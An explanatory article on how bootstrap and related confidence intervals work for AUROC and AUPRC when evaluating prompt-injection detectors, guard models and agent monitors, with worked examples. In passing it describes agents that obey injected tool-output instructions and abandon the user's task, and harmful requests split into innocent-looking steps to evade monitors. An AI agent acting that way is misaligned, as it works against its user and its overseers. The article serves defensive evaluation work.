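# Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for AUROC and AUPRC in Safety Benchmarks: What Resampling the Test Rows Measures and What It Leaves Out

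## Detectors, scores and the two ranking metrics

A bootstrap confidence interval is a range around a measured number, found by redrawing the data at random many times and recording how much the number changes. In AI safety research, these intervals often accompany AUROC and AUPRC, two metrics that summarise how well an automatic detector ranks harmful material above harmless material. The detector may be a guard model (a classifier that screens text entering or leaving a larger model), a probe (a simple classifier that works from a model's internal activations), or a language model instructed to act as a judge. Researchers run the detector on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test items with known labels, then compute the metric and its interval.

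### Rows, labels and scores

Detecting prompt injection is a typical detection task. An AI agent that reads email, calendars and web pages for its user may encounter instructions written there by strangers. A common defence puts a detector between the tools and the agent and drops any tool output that looks like an attack. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen such detectors and two general-purpose language models used as judges. Much of the test material came from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Liu replayed the tool calls that solve each task, once in a clean environment and once with attack text at every point where an outsider could have planted it, and labelled an output "injected" if it differed between the two replays. One of the resulting sets has 585 benign outputs and 432 injected ones.

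For a ranking metric, that set is a table of 1,017 rows. Each row contains a test input, its label, and the detector's score. The injected outputs are the positives and the benign ones are the negatives. Prevalence is the share of rows that are positive, here 432/1,017, or 0.42. A detector is anything that gives each row a score, with higher meaning more likely harmful. Liu's classifiers produce this score directly. For the judges, Liu used the probability of the answer "Yes" relative to "No" at the first generated token. Individual scores can be badly wrong. For example, PIGuard, a detector released in 2025, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a harmless message confirming a password change.

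### Metrics without a threshold

A detector in use needs a threshold, the score above which the system blocks. Each threshold has a true-positive rate (the share of positives flagged, also called recall) and a false-positive rate (the share of negatives flagged). Raising the threshold can lower either rate but never increase it. A metric at a single threshold therefore depends on both the detector and the choice of threshold, and that choice can be unstable. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tuned thresholds on validation data for detectors they had trained. For one architecture, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 depending on the random training seed.

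Threshold-free metrics depend only on how the scores rank the rows. Halving every score would not change them, so detectors with very different scales can be compared. A single number is also practical, because a researcher with hundreds of candidate tests cannot sensibly compare hundreds of curves, as Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013) point out in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*. Most benchmark papers compare methods outside any particular deployment, and McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that people doing so typically know neither the right threshold nor how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm.

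### AUROC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. AUROC is the area under it. The same number has a simpler reading: it is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting one half. On a finite benchmark,

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives).

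The area under the ROC curve equals the pair probability because of how the curve is built. Going through the negatives from the highest score to the lowest, each one moves the curve a small, equal step to the right, at a height equal to the share of positives that score above it. The area is therefore the average of this share over all negatives, which is the pair probability. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives the same argument using integrals, for continuous scores. Liu's set contains 585 × 432 = 252,720 pairs, and PIGuard's AUROC of 0.83 means that it orders roughly 210,000 of them correctly.

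### AUPRC and average precision

Precision is the share of flagged rows that really are positive. The precision-recall curve plots it against recall, and AUPRC is the area under that curve. The usual estimate is average precision (AP), a sum over the distinct scores taken as thresholds from the top down:

AP = Σ (recall at this threshold − recall at the previous one) × precision at this threshold.

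Recall rises only when the threshold passes a positive, so without ties AP is the mean of the precisions at the positives. The function *average_precision_score* in the Python library scikit-learn follows this definition and does not interpolate between points. According to the library's documentation, the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines, is a different calculation and can be too optimistic. Two papers can therefore report different "AUPRC" values for identical scores.

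### Ten rows worked through

Suppose a benchmark has four positives (P) and six negatives (N), and a detector gives each one a different score, ranking them in the order P P N P N N P N N N.

| Rank | Label | Negatives ranked below it | Precision down to here | Recall down to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 6 | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | P | 6 | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 3 | N | | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 4 | P | 5 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
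| 5 | N | | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| 6 | N | | 3/6 | 3/4 |
| 7 | P | 3 | 4/7 | 4/4 |
| 8 | N | | 4/8 | 4/4 |
| 9 | N | | 4/9 | 4/4 |
| 10 | N | | 4/10 | 4/4 |

There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The positives outrank 6, 6, 5 and 3 negatives, 20 in all, so AUROC is 20/24 = 0.833. AP is the mean of the precisions at the four positives, (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/7)/4 = 0.830. (The trapezoidal rule gives 0.811 here, so it is not always the more generous of the two.)

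The two values are close only by coincidence in this ordering. Swapping ranks 3 and 4 puts one more pair in the right order and raises AUROC to 21/24, or 0.875. Swapping ranks 6 and 7 instead also raises AUROC to 0.875. AP, however, rises to 0.893 after the first swap and only to 0.854 after the second. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any adjacent pair in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC gains more when the corrected pair has a higher score.

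AUROC and AUPRC differ in how they weight false positives. AUROC is 1 minus the average false-positive rate, taken over thresholds at the positives' scores. In the example, those rates are 0, 0, 1/6 and 1/2, which average 1/6. AUPRC is 1 minus the share of rows that are negative times a similar average, in which each false-positive rate is first divided by the share of all rows flagged at that threshold. Few rows are flagged near the top of the ranking, so the divisor is small and a false positive there has a large effect on AUPRC.

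People disagree about which behaviour is preferable. Su and colleagues favour AP where the top of the ranking matters most. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) objects that AUPRC has "no clear interpretation" and mixes prevalence into what should be a measure of discrimination. McDermott and colleagues reject the widespread belief that AUPRC is the better metric whenever positives are rare. They argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter most in the intended use. This seems right for guard models, since an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms has reason to care about the top of the ranking at any prevalence.

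Neither area is enough to determine whether a detector is usable. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, separate a ranking view of detection from a deployment view for this reason, and Liu's results show how much the two can differ. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign outputs, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections, despite its AUROC of 0.83. A judge built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 57.4%. A detector could rank Liu's 1,017 rows perfectly except for six benign outputs that score above everything else. Its AUROC would be 0.99 and its AP about 0.94. But any threshold low enough to catch an injection would also flag those six, which are more than 1% of the 585 benign outputs, so at the 1% limit the detector would catch nothing.

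### Chance levels

A detector whose scores carry no information has an AUROC of 0.5, because a random positive is as likely to score below a random negative as above it. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negatives above positives. Liu found an AUROC of 0.32 for ProtectAI v2, another released detector, on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code.

The chance level for AUPRC is the prevalence. If scores are unrelated to labels, the flagged rows contain positives in the same proportion as the whole table at any threshold. The chance level is 0.40 in the ten-row example. In Liu's sets, it is 0.42 for AgentDojo, 0.67 for BIPIA (2,435 injected rows and 1,200 benign ones), and 0.28 for a set made from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. These proportions reflect how Liu built the sets. Liu notes that benign outputs are far more common than injected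 ones in real traffic.

AUPRC also changes with prevalence when the detector is informative. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, took 100 positive and 100 negative scores and repeated every negative until there were 9,900. This left the share of correctly ranked positive-negative pairs unchanged, so AUROC stayed at 0.866, but AP fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Similarly, with ten copies of each negative in the ten rows, AUROC is still 0.833 and AP drops to 0.587.

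An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence. Akinrele and Gowda report 0.954 for a simple word-frequency classifier on a test set where 109 of 149 prompts were attacks, so the chance level was 0.73. On a balanced set from other sources, the same type of classifier reached 0.718, against a chance level of 0.50. Su and colleagues suggest rescaling the score as (AP − prevalence)/(1 − prevalence), which puts chance at 0 and a perfect score at 1. On this scale, the two results are about 0.83 and 0.44.

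Prevalence is the chance level of AP for a large population, but with few rows a random ranking has a higher AP on average. Baygin and colleagues give the extreme case of one positive and one negative, where the two possible orders have AP values of 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75 at a prevalence of 0.5. For ten rows with four positives, the average over random orders is 0.529, compared with a prevalence of 0.40. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the average is only about 0.01 above prevalence.

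### What a confidence interval claims

The 0.833 in the worked example is an estimate of the AUROC that the same detector would have on the whole population of rows from which the ten are a sample. For a benchmark, this population is partly an idealisation, because benchmark builders seldom draw items at random from a well-defined pool. But anyone who treats the result as more than a fact about those ten rows is assuming some such population.

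A confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a method that should, in a stated share of samples, contain the true value. Liu gives 95% intervals for the detection rates at 1% false alarms. The interval runs from 52.5% to 62.7% for the Qwen judge and from 26.6% to 75.2% for a second judge, built on Llama-3.1-8B. The second interval is wider because a few high-scoring benign outputs make the threshold unstable. If many researchers each drew fresh rows from the same population and applied the same method, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. This does not mean that the Llama judge's true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 26.6% and 75.2%. The true rate and these two endpoints are fixed, so the rate either lies between them or does not. Nor will 95% of later estimates necessarily fall inside the interval from one particular sample.

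Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which a method's interval contains the true value, and it can differ from the method's stated confidence level. For example, the textbook 95% interval for a proportion is the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a detector classifies 90% of the population correctly, it will get every row right in 35% of ten-row samples. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval is the single point 1.0, which misses 0.9. Over all possible outcomes, the method's coverage is about 65%. Better methods exist for simple proportions. Baygin and colleagues use one that gives an interval from 0.348 to 0.933 for seven correct out of ten, which is still wide because ten cases do not support much more precision.

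### Two questions about a detector

Liu's intervals are for detectors that were already trained. The released version of PIGuard, for example, gives each row one score. Liu kept those scores fixed and resampled the rows, so the interval reflects how PIGuard might do on other rows of the same kind. Akinrele and Gowda instead trained their detectors on three different random splits of the data and reported the mean and standard deviation. For RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier, AUROC on the matching test sets was 0.982 ± 0.007. The 0.007 is the standard deviation across three trained models, each with its own test rows.

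The two kinds of margin look much the same in a results table, but they apply to different questions. Someone about to install PIGuard wants to know how good that particular detector is. A researcher who claims that one training method beats another needs to know how good a detector the method would produce the next time, and a narrow interval around a single trained model doesn't show that.

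## How resampling test rows produces an interval

A row bootstrap estimates how much a detector's AUROC depends on the choice of test rows by drawing new samples from the benchmark's existing rows, while the detector and its scores stay fixed. Rebuilding the benchmark a few thousand times from fresh rows would measure this more directly, but it is impractical. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed and named the bootstrap in 1979 as a substitute that needs only the data already collected.

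### The procedure

The starting point is a table of N rows, each with a label and a stored score.

1. Compute the metric on all N rows. This is the estimate that the paper reports.
2. Draw N rows from the table at random with replacement. Each row goes back after it comes up, so some rows appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the metric on the drawn rows in the same way as in step 1. The drawn set, or the metric computed on it, is a replicate.
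4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually between 1,000 and 10,000.
5. Sort the replicates and read an interval off them. The simplest 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The rows must be drawn with replacement, because N draws without replacement would return the same table every time. With replacement, each row has a (1 − 1/N)^N chance of being left out of a replicate. That chance is about 37% for all but the smallest tables, so a typical replicate contains about 63% of the distinct rows.

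The method takes little compute because the detector never runs again. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9,999 replicates of AUROC on one core of an ordinary laptop took 23 seconds for 1,000 rows and about a minute for 10,000.

### Why the observed rows can stand in for the population

θ is the metric's true value in the population, θ̂ is the estimate from the table, and θ* is a replicate. The researcher wants to know how the estimate's error, θ̂ − θ, varies from one table to another, but θ is unknown and there is only one table.

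Resampling treats the table of test rows as the population. The table's metric θ̂ is known, so the researcher can compute the error θ* − θ̂ for as many replicates as she likes. The bootstrap assumes that replicates vary around θ̂ roughly as the metric would vary around its population value across tables drawn from the population. This assumption is reasonable when the table is large enough to resemble the population, and it becomes less reliable as the table shrinks.

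Resampling does not bring the estimate closer to the truth. If a detector scores 0.90 on a benchmark with unusually easy rows, but its population value is 0.85, the replicates will gather around 0.90. A replicate also cannot contain a kind of row that the benchmark lacks. Suppose one positive in 200 is an attack in some unusual encoding. A benchmark with 100 positives has about a 61% chance of containing no such attack, in which case no replicate will contain one either. André and colleagues describe a similar problem in segmentation (outlining organs or tumours in scans), where small samples without outliers gave intervals that were too narrow.

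The method also assumes that the rows are independent draws. Several photographs of one patient are not independent, nor are several attacks written from one template. Such data require resampling whole groups, which a later section covers.

### What the interval refers to

The interval estimates this fixed detector's AUROC or AUPRC on the population the test rows were drawn from. For AUPRC, that value also depends on the prevalence of positives in the population.

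The interval measures row-sampling variability, meaning how much the metric of one fixed detector would change with another draw of test rows. The fixed detector includes everything that went into the scores: the trained weights, the random seed behind them, and a judge's prompt and sampling settings. Changing any of these gives a different detector and a different quantity to estimate.

André and colleagues use the same definition. They treat a trained model as a fixed function and leave out variability in the learning procedure, because they are concerned with a hospital about to deploy one particular model.

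### One replicate by hand

The ten rows from the previous section had the order P P N P N N P N N N, with an AUROC of 0.833 and an AP of 0.830. Suppose we draw ten rows from them with replacement, and the rows ranked 1 to 10 are drawn 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times.

| Original rank | Label | Copies | Negatives below each copy | Precision down to here | Recall down to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
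| 1 | P | 0 | | | |
| 2 | P | 1 | 6 | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | N | 2 | | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | P | 1 | 4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| 5 | N | 1 | | 2/5 | 2/4 |
| 6 | N | 0 | | | |
| 7 | P | 2 | 3 | 4/7 | 4/4 |
| 8 | N | 1 | | 4/8 | 4/4 |
| 9 | N | 1 | | 4/9 | 4/4 |
| 10 | N | 1 | | 4/10 | 4/4 |

This replicate happens to contain four positives and six negatives, like the original. The positives rank above the negatives in 6 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 16 of the 24 positive-negative pairs, so AUROC is 16/24 = 0.667. AP sums each gain in recall times the precision at that point: 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/4 + 2/4 × 4/7 = 0.661. Both values are well below the original estimates because the draw left out the top-ranked positive and included the highest negative and the lowest positive twice each.

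The original rows all had different scores, but the replicate has ties because copies of a row share its score. These ties do not affect AUROC, because copies also share a label and a tie counts one half only when it is between a positive and a negative. AP, however, can depend on how the code handles ties. The calculation above puts both copies of rank 7 under one threshold, as scikit-learn does, and gives both the precision 4/7. Code that steps through the list row by row gives the first copy 3/6 and the second 4/7, which lowers AP from 0.661 to 0.643. A shared threshold never gives a lower AP than the row-by-row method, because precision rises or stays level with each further copy of a positive.

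The gap is small here, but it always has the same sign, and it appears in the replicates even when the original table has no ties. A researcher who writes a fast AP function for the resampling loop should therefore check it against the function used for the published estimate. André and colleagues rewrote AUC (their name for AUROC) and AP for speed and tested their versions against the originals.

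### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

Several methods can turn a set of replicates into two endpoints. Ten rows are few enough to compare these methods exactly, without random draws. If every replicate keeps four positives and six negatives, 16,170 different replicates are possible. When each is weighted by its probability, about 16% have an AUROC of exactly 1 and 3.4% have an AUROC of 0.5 or lower, including 1.6% strictly below 0.5.

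The **percentile interval** uses the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the replicates as its endpoints, without adjustment. Here it runs from 0.50 to 1.00, so with only ten rows, we cannot distinguish this detector from one that guesses or from a perfect one.

The **basic interval**, also called the reverse percentile interval, follows more literally from the reasoning about errors. If replicates go as far as 0.333 below the estimate, then the estimate may lie as far as 0.333 below the truth, so the distance belongs on the upper side. In symbols, with q for a quantile of the replicates, the endpoints are

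2θ̂ − q(97.5%) and 2θ̂ − q(2.5%).

For the ten rows, the basic interval runs from 0.67 to 1.17. No AUROC can exceed 1, so part of the interval is impossible, and the lower end now looks reassuringly far from chance. When a metric has a maximum, its bootstrap replicates tend to have a long tail towards low values, and the basic interval wrongly places that tail above the estimate.

The **BCa interval** (bias-corrected and accelerated), which Efron published in 1987, also takes quantiles of the replicates but moves the levels at which it reads them. It uses two constants. The bias constant z₀ depends on the share of replicates at or below the estimate and is zero when that share is exactly one half. The acceleration a corrects for skewness. To compute it, leave each row out in turn, recompute the metric, and let dᵢ be the average of these leave-one-out values minus the value without row i.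 Then

a = Σdᵢ³ / (6 × (Σdᵢ²)^1.5).

With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, BCa reads its endpoints at the levels

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z))),

where z is −1.96 for the lower endpoint and +1.96 for the upper one. If both constants are zero, the levels are 2.5% and 97.5% and the result is the percentile interval.

In the example, 50.1% of the replicates are at or below the estimate, so the bias correction z₀ is close to zero. The leave-one-out values are skewed, however. Dropping the positive at rank 7 raises AUROC to 0.944, while dropping either of the top two positives lowers it only to 0.778. This skew makes the acceleration a about −0.046, which shifts both percentile levels down slightly, to roughly 1.6% and 96.4%.

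BCa breaks down when leaving out a row hardly ever changes the metric. André and colleagues found that its coverage for a median got worse as samples grew, because the leave-one-out medians can take at most three values. Deleting almost any row usually changes AUROC and AP, except when a detector ranks every row correctly. Each leave-one-out value is then 1, and the formula for the acceleration a divides zero by zero. The percentile method still returns an interval in this case, but it contains only the value 1.

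### Fixed or varying numbers of positives

The enumeration above used a stratified bootstrap, which resamples positives and negatives separately, so every replicate had four positives and six negatives. The plain bootstrap draws from all the rows together, so the number of positives varies. With these ten rows, 94% of plain replicates contain between two and seven positives, a prevalence of 0.2 to 0.7.

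The choice between stratified and plain resampling should depend on how the benchmark's rows were collected. If the builder chose to write 200 attacks and 200 harmless prompts, another benchmark built the same way would have the same counts, and stratified resampling keeps them fixed. If the rows are a random day's traffic labeled afterwards, the number of attacks varies by chance, and the plain bootstrap is a closer match because it lets that number vary. Most safety benchmarks have counts chosen in advance. The choice matters less for AUROC, whose population value does not depend on prevalence, than for AP, whose population value does.

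When positives are scarce, plain resampling can also produce a replicate with no positives, which leaves recall and AUROC undefined. With P positives among N rows, the probability of this is (1 − P/N)^N. If positives are a small fraction of the rows, this is close to e^(−P), whatever the size of the benchmark.

| Positives in the benchmark | Chance that a replicate has none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
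| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

When a resample contains no positives, some functions stop with an error, which the user will notice. Others return a missing value that a later step drops. If the code records a zero instead, it can badly distort the interval. With three positives, 5% of the replicates are zeros, so the lower end of a 95% percentile interval is zero however well the detector ranks positives above negatives.

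Redrawing the empty replicates is harmless when there are few of them. Stratifying avoids them, but it doesn't make up for too little data. With three positives, one in nine stratified replicates, on average, contains the same positive three times. An interval from such a benchmark mostly reflects the scores of those three rows.

### How many replicates are enough

Two kinds of randomness affect a bootstrap interval. The first comes from the test rows, and only more rows can reduce it. Interval width typically shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so halving it takes four times as many rows. The second comes from the resampling itself, so two runs with different random draws give slightly different endpoints. More replicates reduce this difference and require only more computing time.

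The endpoints of a 95% interval are in the tails, where replicates are sparse. Of 1,000 replicates, an average of 25 fall below the true 2.5% quantile, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the reported lower endpoint may actually be the 2% or 3% quantile. With 10,000 replicates, the average is 250 and the standard deviation is about 16, which reduces the uncertainty in the quantile level to about 0.16 percentage points. A few hundred replicates are enough for a rough standard error.

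André and colleagues cite advice that 1,000 replicates are often enough, and other advice to use 10,000 routinely. They used 9,999, the default in the Python library SciPy. This number is chosen so that the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are exactly the 250th and 9,750th sorted values, which avoids averaging neighbouring values. The calculation takes seconds on most benchmarks, so there is little reason to use fewer.

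### How often the intervals contain the true value

Testing whether these intervals work requires a population whose true metric is known. André and colleagues built such populations from the outputs of 19 trained models on 12 medical image classification tasks, which included chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin lesions. For each of the 228 combinations of model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's raw outputs and treated it as the population. They drew 10,000 simulated test sets at each of nine sizes from 10 to 250 rows, computed intervals on every test set, and counted how many contained the true value. For some metrics they added larger test sets, with 3,500 draws per size.

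For AUC, the percentile interval needed only about 25 rows to reach at least 92.5% coverage in the median combination, against a target of 95%. BCa did somewhat better than the percentile method for AUC in small samples. However, a method can reach its coverage target by giving very wide intervals, so good coverage at that size does not mean the result is precise. Even with 1,000 rows, the AUC interval in the median combination was still wider than 0.05.

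The basic interval had the worst coverage in most settings, mainly because of its position. On average it was 0.003 away from the percentile interval, which lowered its coverage by about two percentage points.

The results for AP depended on how the study averaged over classes. Half of the tasks had more than two classes. "Macro" averaging computes the metric for each class against the rest and takes the mean, while "micro" averaging pools all the row-and-class pairs and computes the metric once. For macro AP, the percentile and BCa intervals approached the target coverage very slowly, and the basic interval, usually the worst, performed best. André and colleagues suspect that the usual AP estimator is biased upwards in small samples, which the basic method can partly offset, but they note that this does not explain why micro AP was unaffected.

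A safety benchmark with one positive class is probably closer to the macro case than to the micro case. With two classes whose scores add up to one, macro AUC is the ordinary AUROC, and macro AP is the mean of two APs, one with each class treated as positive. Micro averaging counts every row once per class, which a normal guard-model evaluation does not do. The good results for micro AP are therefore only weak evidence that an interval around a benchmark's AUPRC can be trusted.

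The intervals were least reliable when the classes were imbalanced. In one set of skin images, only 2% belonged to the rarer class. For seven models with 98% accuracy on this set, percentile intervals for accuracy computed from 50 rows contained the true value only 57% to 69% of the time. A model with 98% accuracy makes no mistakes in 36% of such samples, and the interval then shrinks to a single point, as the textbook interval for a proportion does. These figures are for accuracy, not a ranking metric, but a benchmark with only a handful of positives can fail in a similar way, because resampling cannot add mistakes that are absent from the sample.

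It is unclear how far results from medical images carry over to guard models. The calculation uses only scores and labels, so the subject of the images doesn't matter in itself, but the shape of the score distribution might. The simulated outputs were smooth, whereas many guard models assign nearly all rows scores close to 0 or 1, and judges that answer on a ten-point scale produce many ties. The study also measured coverage against its own fitted distributions, as its authors acknowledge, although changing the fitting method did not alter the main findings. For AUROC, with at least a few dozen rows in each class, the percentile and BCa methods both look defensible. SciPy's bootstrap function uses BCa by default, so it is worth stating which method produced an interval.

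### A model statement

A caption with only "95% bootstrap CI" leaves out most of the choices in this section. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives one of the fullest descriptions of them in a safety paper. Its benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user has split a harmful request into innocent-looking steps. In others, a tool result contains an injected instruction. A monitor, usually a prompted language model, reads each transcript as it unfolds and gives suspicion scores from 1 to 10. The highest of these is the transcript's score, so each transcript is one row.

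For their three main monitors, they report percentile intervals from 2,000 stratified replicates. They resample harmless and harmful transcripts separately, and also keep the easier and harder versions of the split-request attack in separate strata. Tied scores count one half in the AUC. They use the same draws for every monitor so that they can also compute intervals for the differences between monitors. A monitor that reads the whole conversation but judges only the agent's latest action has an AUC of 0.952 on the split-request transcripts, with an interval from 0.940 to 0.963.

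They also report recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%, which requires a threshold that they select on the test transcripts. They select it again in every replicate so that the interval includes the instability of the choice. The same applies to anything else chosen by looking at the test rows, such as the best layer for a probe. Holding the choice fixed across replicates would treat a lucky pick as if it had been settled in advance.

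In some replicates no threshold meets the 10% limit, and Pramod and colleagues count the recall in these as zero. This happened in 12% of the replicates for their simplest monitor. Its recall was 0.784, but the lower end of its interval is 0.000. They state that the zero comes from this convention. Without that explanation, a reader could take it for a finding about the monitor.

Pramod and colleagues state that the split into calibration and evaluation data, the transcripts, the stored scores and the labels all stayed fixed, so the intervals "carry trace-sampling variation only". The intervals leave out the randomness of the monitor's own answers, the language model that wrote the transcripts, and mistakes in the labels. Yet elsewhere Pramod and colleagues expect the results of two commercial monitors, whose answers vary between runs, to move "within the reported intervals" on a rerun. Resampling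 stored scores gives no basis for that expectation, because each monitor was run only once.

Their list also leaves out how the transcripts are related. The 2,828 injection transcripts come from only 947 pairings of a user's task with an injected one. Most pairings have three versions: the agent obeys the injection and finishes the user's task, obeys it and abandons the task, or ignores it. The bootstrap draws these transcripts one at a time, as though they were unrelated. If some pairings are easier for a monitor than others, the transcripts contain less independent information than their number suggests, and the intervals may be too narrow.

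## Intervals for AUROC

The pairs that AUROC counts share rows, so they are not independent even when the rows are. In Liu's AgentDojo set, each of the 432 positives appears in 585 of the 252,720 pairs. An injected output with a blatant attack scores higher than nearly all 585 negatives, while one with a well-hidden attack may score lower than most of them. The precision of AUROC therefore depends on the number of rows in each class, and the number of pairs is a poor guide to it. If the 252,720 pairs were independent, PIGuard's AUROC of 0.83 would have a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples) of 0.00075. A formula that allows for the shared rows gives about 0.0135, eighteen times as large.

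### The Hanley–McNeil formula

That formula is the one that Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, offered to radiologists who had no specialised software. With P positives, N negatives and a true AUROC of θ,

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (PN).

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outrank the same random negative. Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outranks two random negatives. If pairs that share a row were independent, both probabilities would equal θ², and the variance would reduce to θ(1 − θ)/(PN), as for a simple proportion. The differences Q₁ − θ² and Q₂ − θ² measure how strongly pairs that share a row tend to be ranked correctly or incorrectly together.

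There are two ways to obtain Q₁ and Q₂. A researcher who has the scores can count them directly. A reader who has only the published AUROC and the class sizes can assume that the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution, which gives

Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ).

This lets readers put a rough interval around almost any published AUROC. When even less information is available, Cortes and Mohri's *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve* derives intervals from a classifier's error rate and the class sizes, without assuming any distribution.

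In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The AUROC is 0.893, and its standard error, with Q₁ and Q₂ counted from the ratings, is 0.032. Hanley and McNeil compare this with an experiment in which the reader sees separate pairs of scans, each scan appearing once, and picks the abnormal scan in each pair. That experiment would need about 100 pairs to reach a standard error of 0.03. The 2,958 overlapping pairs from the 109 scans therefore give about the same precision as 100 separate pairs, but the separate pairs would require 200 scans.

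### The scarcer class

At an AUROC of 0.90, the exponential assumption gives Q₁ = 0.818 and Q₂ = 0.853, so the two differences from θ² are 0.0082 and 0.0426. For 20 positives and 200 negatives,

SE² = (0.09 + 19 × 0.0082 + 199 × 0.0426) / 4,000 = 0.00218,

and the standard error is 0.047. The table compares this with other class sizes. Its fourth column gives the number of separate pairs that would be equally precise. The last column replaces the exponential assumption with two normal distributions of equal spread.

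| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | Equivalent separate pairs | Standard error, equal normals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.047 | 41 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 0.046 | 42 | 0.033 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.016 | 353 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.025 | 142 | 0.035 |

Multiplying the negatives by 100 adds 396,000 pairs and lowers the standard error by about 1%. Multiplying the positives by ten lowers it by two thirds. The reason is clearer in the formula's approximate form for large samples:

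SE² ≈ (Q₂ − θ²)/P + (Q₁ − θ²)/N.

Each class contributes its own term to the variance, and adding negatives shrinks only the term containing N. With 20 positives, the standard error cannot fall below 0.046, however many negatives the benchmark has. In *ROC Confidence Bands*, Macskassy, Provost and Rosset (2005) cite a similar result for the whole ROC curve, that its variance depends mainly on the number of examples in the minority class.

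Safety benchmarks often have fewer positives than negatives because good attacks are harder to collect than harmless text. The AUROC is then less precise than a total of 20,020 rows would suggest, and the size of the smaller class is a much better guide to its precision.

The standard error also depends on which class is scarce. In the exponential column, it is 0.025 with 20 negatives and 0.047 with 20 positives. Under the exponential assumption, an AUROC of 0.90 implies that the positives' scores are nine times as spread out as the negatives', so a small sample of positives is less reliable than an equally small sample of negatives. The asymmetry disappears with two normal distributions of equal variance. Hanley and McNeil found that the assumed distribution made little difference, which holds in the row with 200 of each class, but it can matter a good deal when the class sizes are unequal.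 Blume (2009), in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve*, warns that sample-size calculations are very sensitive to the two correlations behind the variance, for which researchers seldom have reliable values before a study.

It is hard to say in general which column is closer to the truth for guard models. Macskassy and colleagues cite evidence that common machine-learning methods usually spread the scores of positives more widely than those of negatives, but a benchmark full of deliberately confusing harmless prompts could reverse this. The formula is best used for planning a benchmark or checking someone else's number, since anyone who has the scores can estimate the variance from them directly.

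### DeLong's method and the bootstrap

The standard way to do so comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. Their method gives every row a component. For a positive, it is the share of negatives that the row outranks. For a negative, it is the share of positives that outrank the row. Ties count one half in both. The positives' components average to the AUROC, and so do the negatives'. The variance estimate is

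SE² = (sample variance of the positives' components)/P + (sample variance of the negatives' components)/N,

and the 95% interval is the AUROC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

The ten rows from earlier, in the order P P N P N N P N N N, have these components:

| Class | Components | Mean | Sample variance | Divided by class size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 1, 1, 5/6, 1/2 | 0.833 | 0.0556 | 0.0139 |
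| Negatives | 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1, 1 | 0.833 | 0.0417 | 0.0069 |

The last column adds up to 0.0208, so the standard error is 0.144 and the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.12. The positive at rank 7, with a component of 1/2, accounts for more of the variance than any other row. A practical advantage of the method is that sorting the rows by component shows which ones the result depends on most.

The components are closely related to the leave-one-out values that BCa uses. The jackknife, a resampling method that predates the bootstrap, turns each of those values into a "pseudovalue". For the positive at rank 7, whose removal raises the AUROC to 0.944, the pseudovalue is 4 × 0.833 − 3 × 0.944 = 0.5, which equals the row's component. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* (1997) derives the general link and concludes that the choice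 between the two methods can be left to the user's preference.

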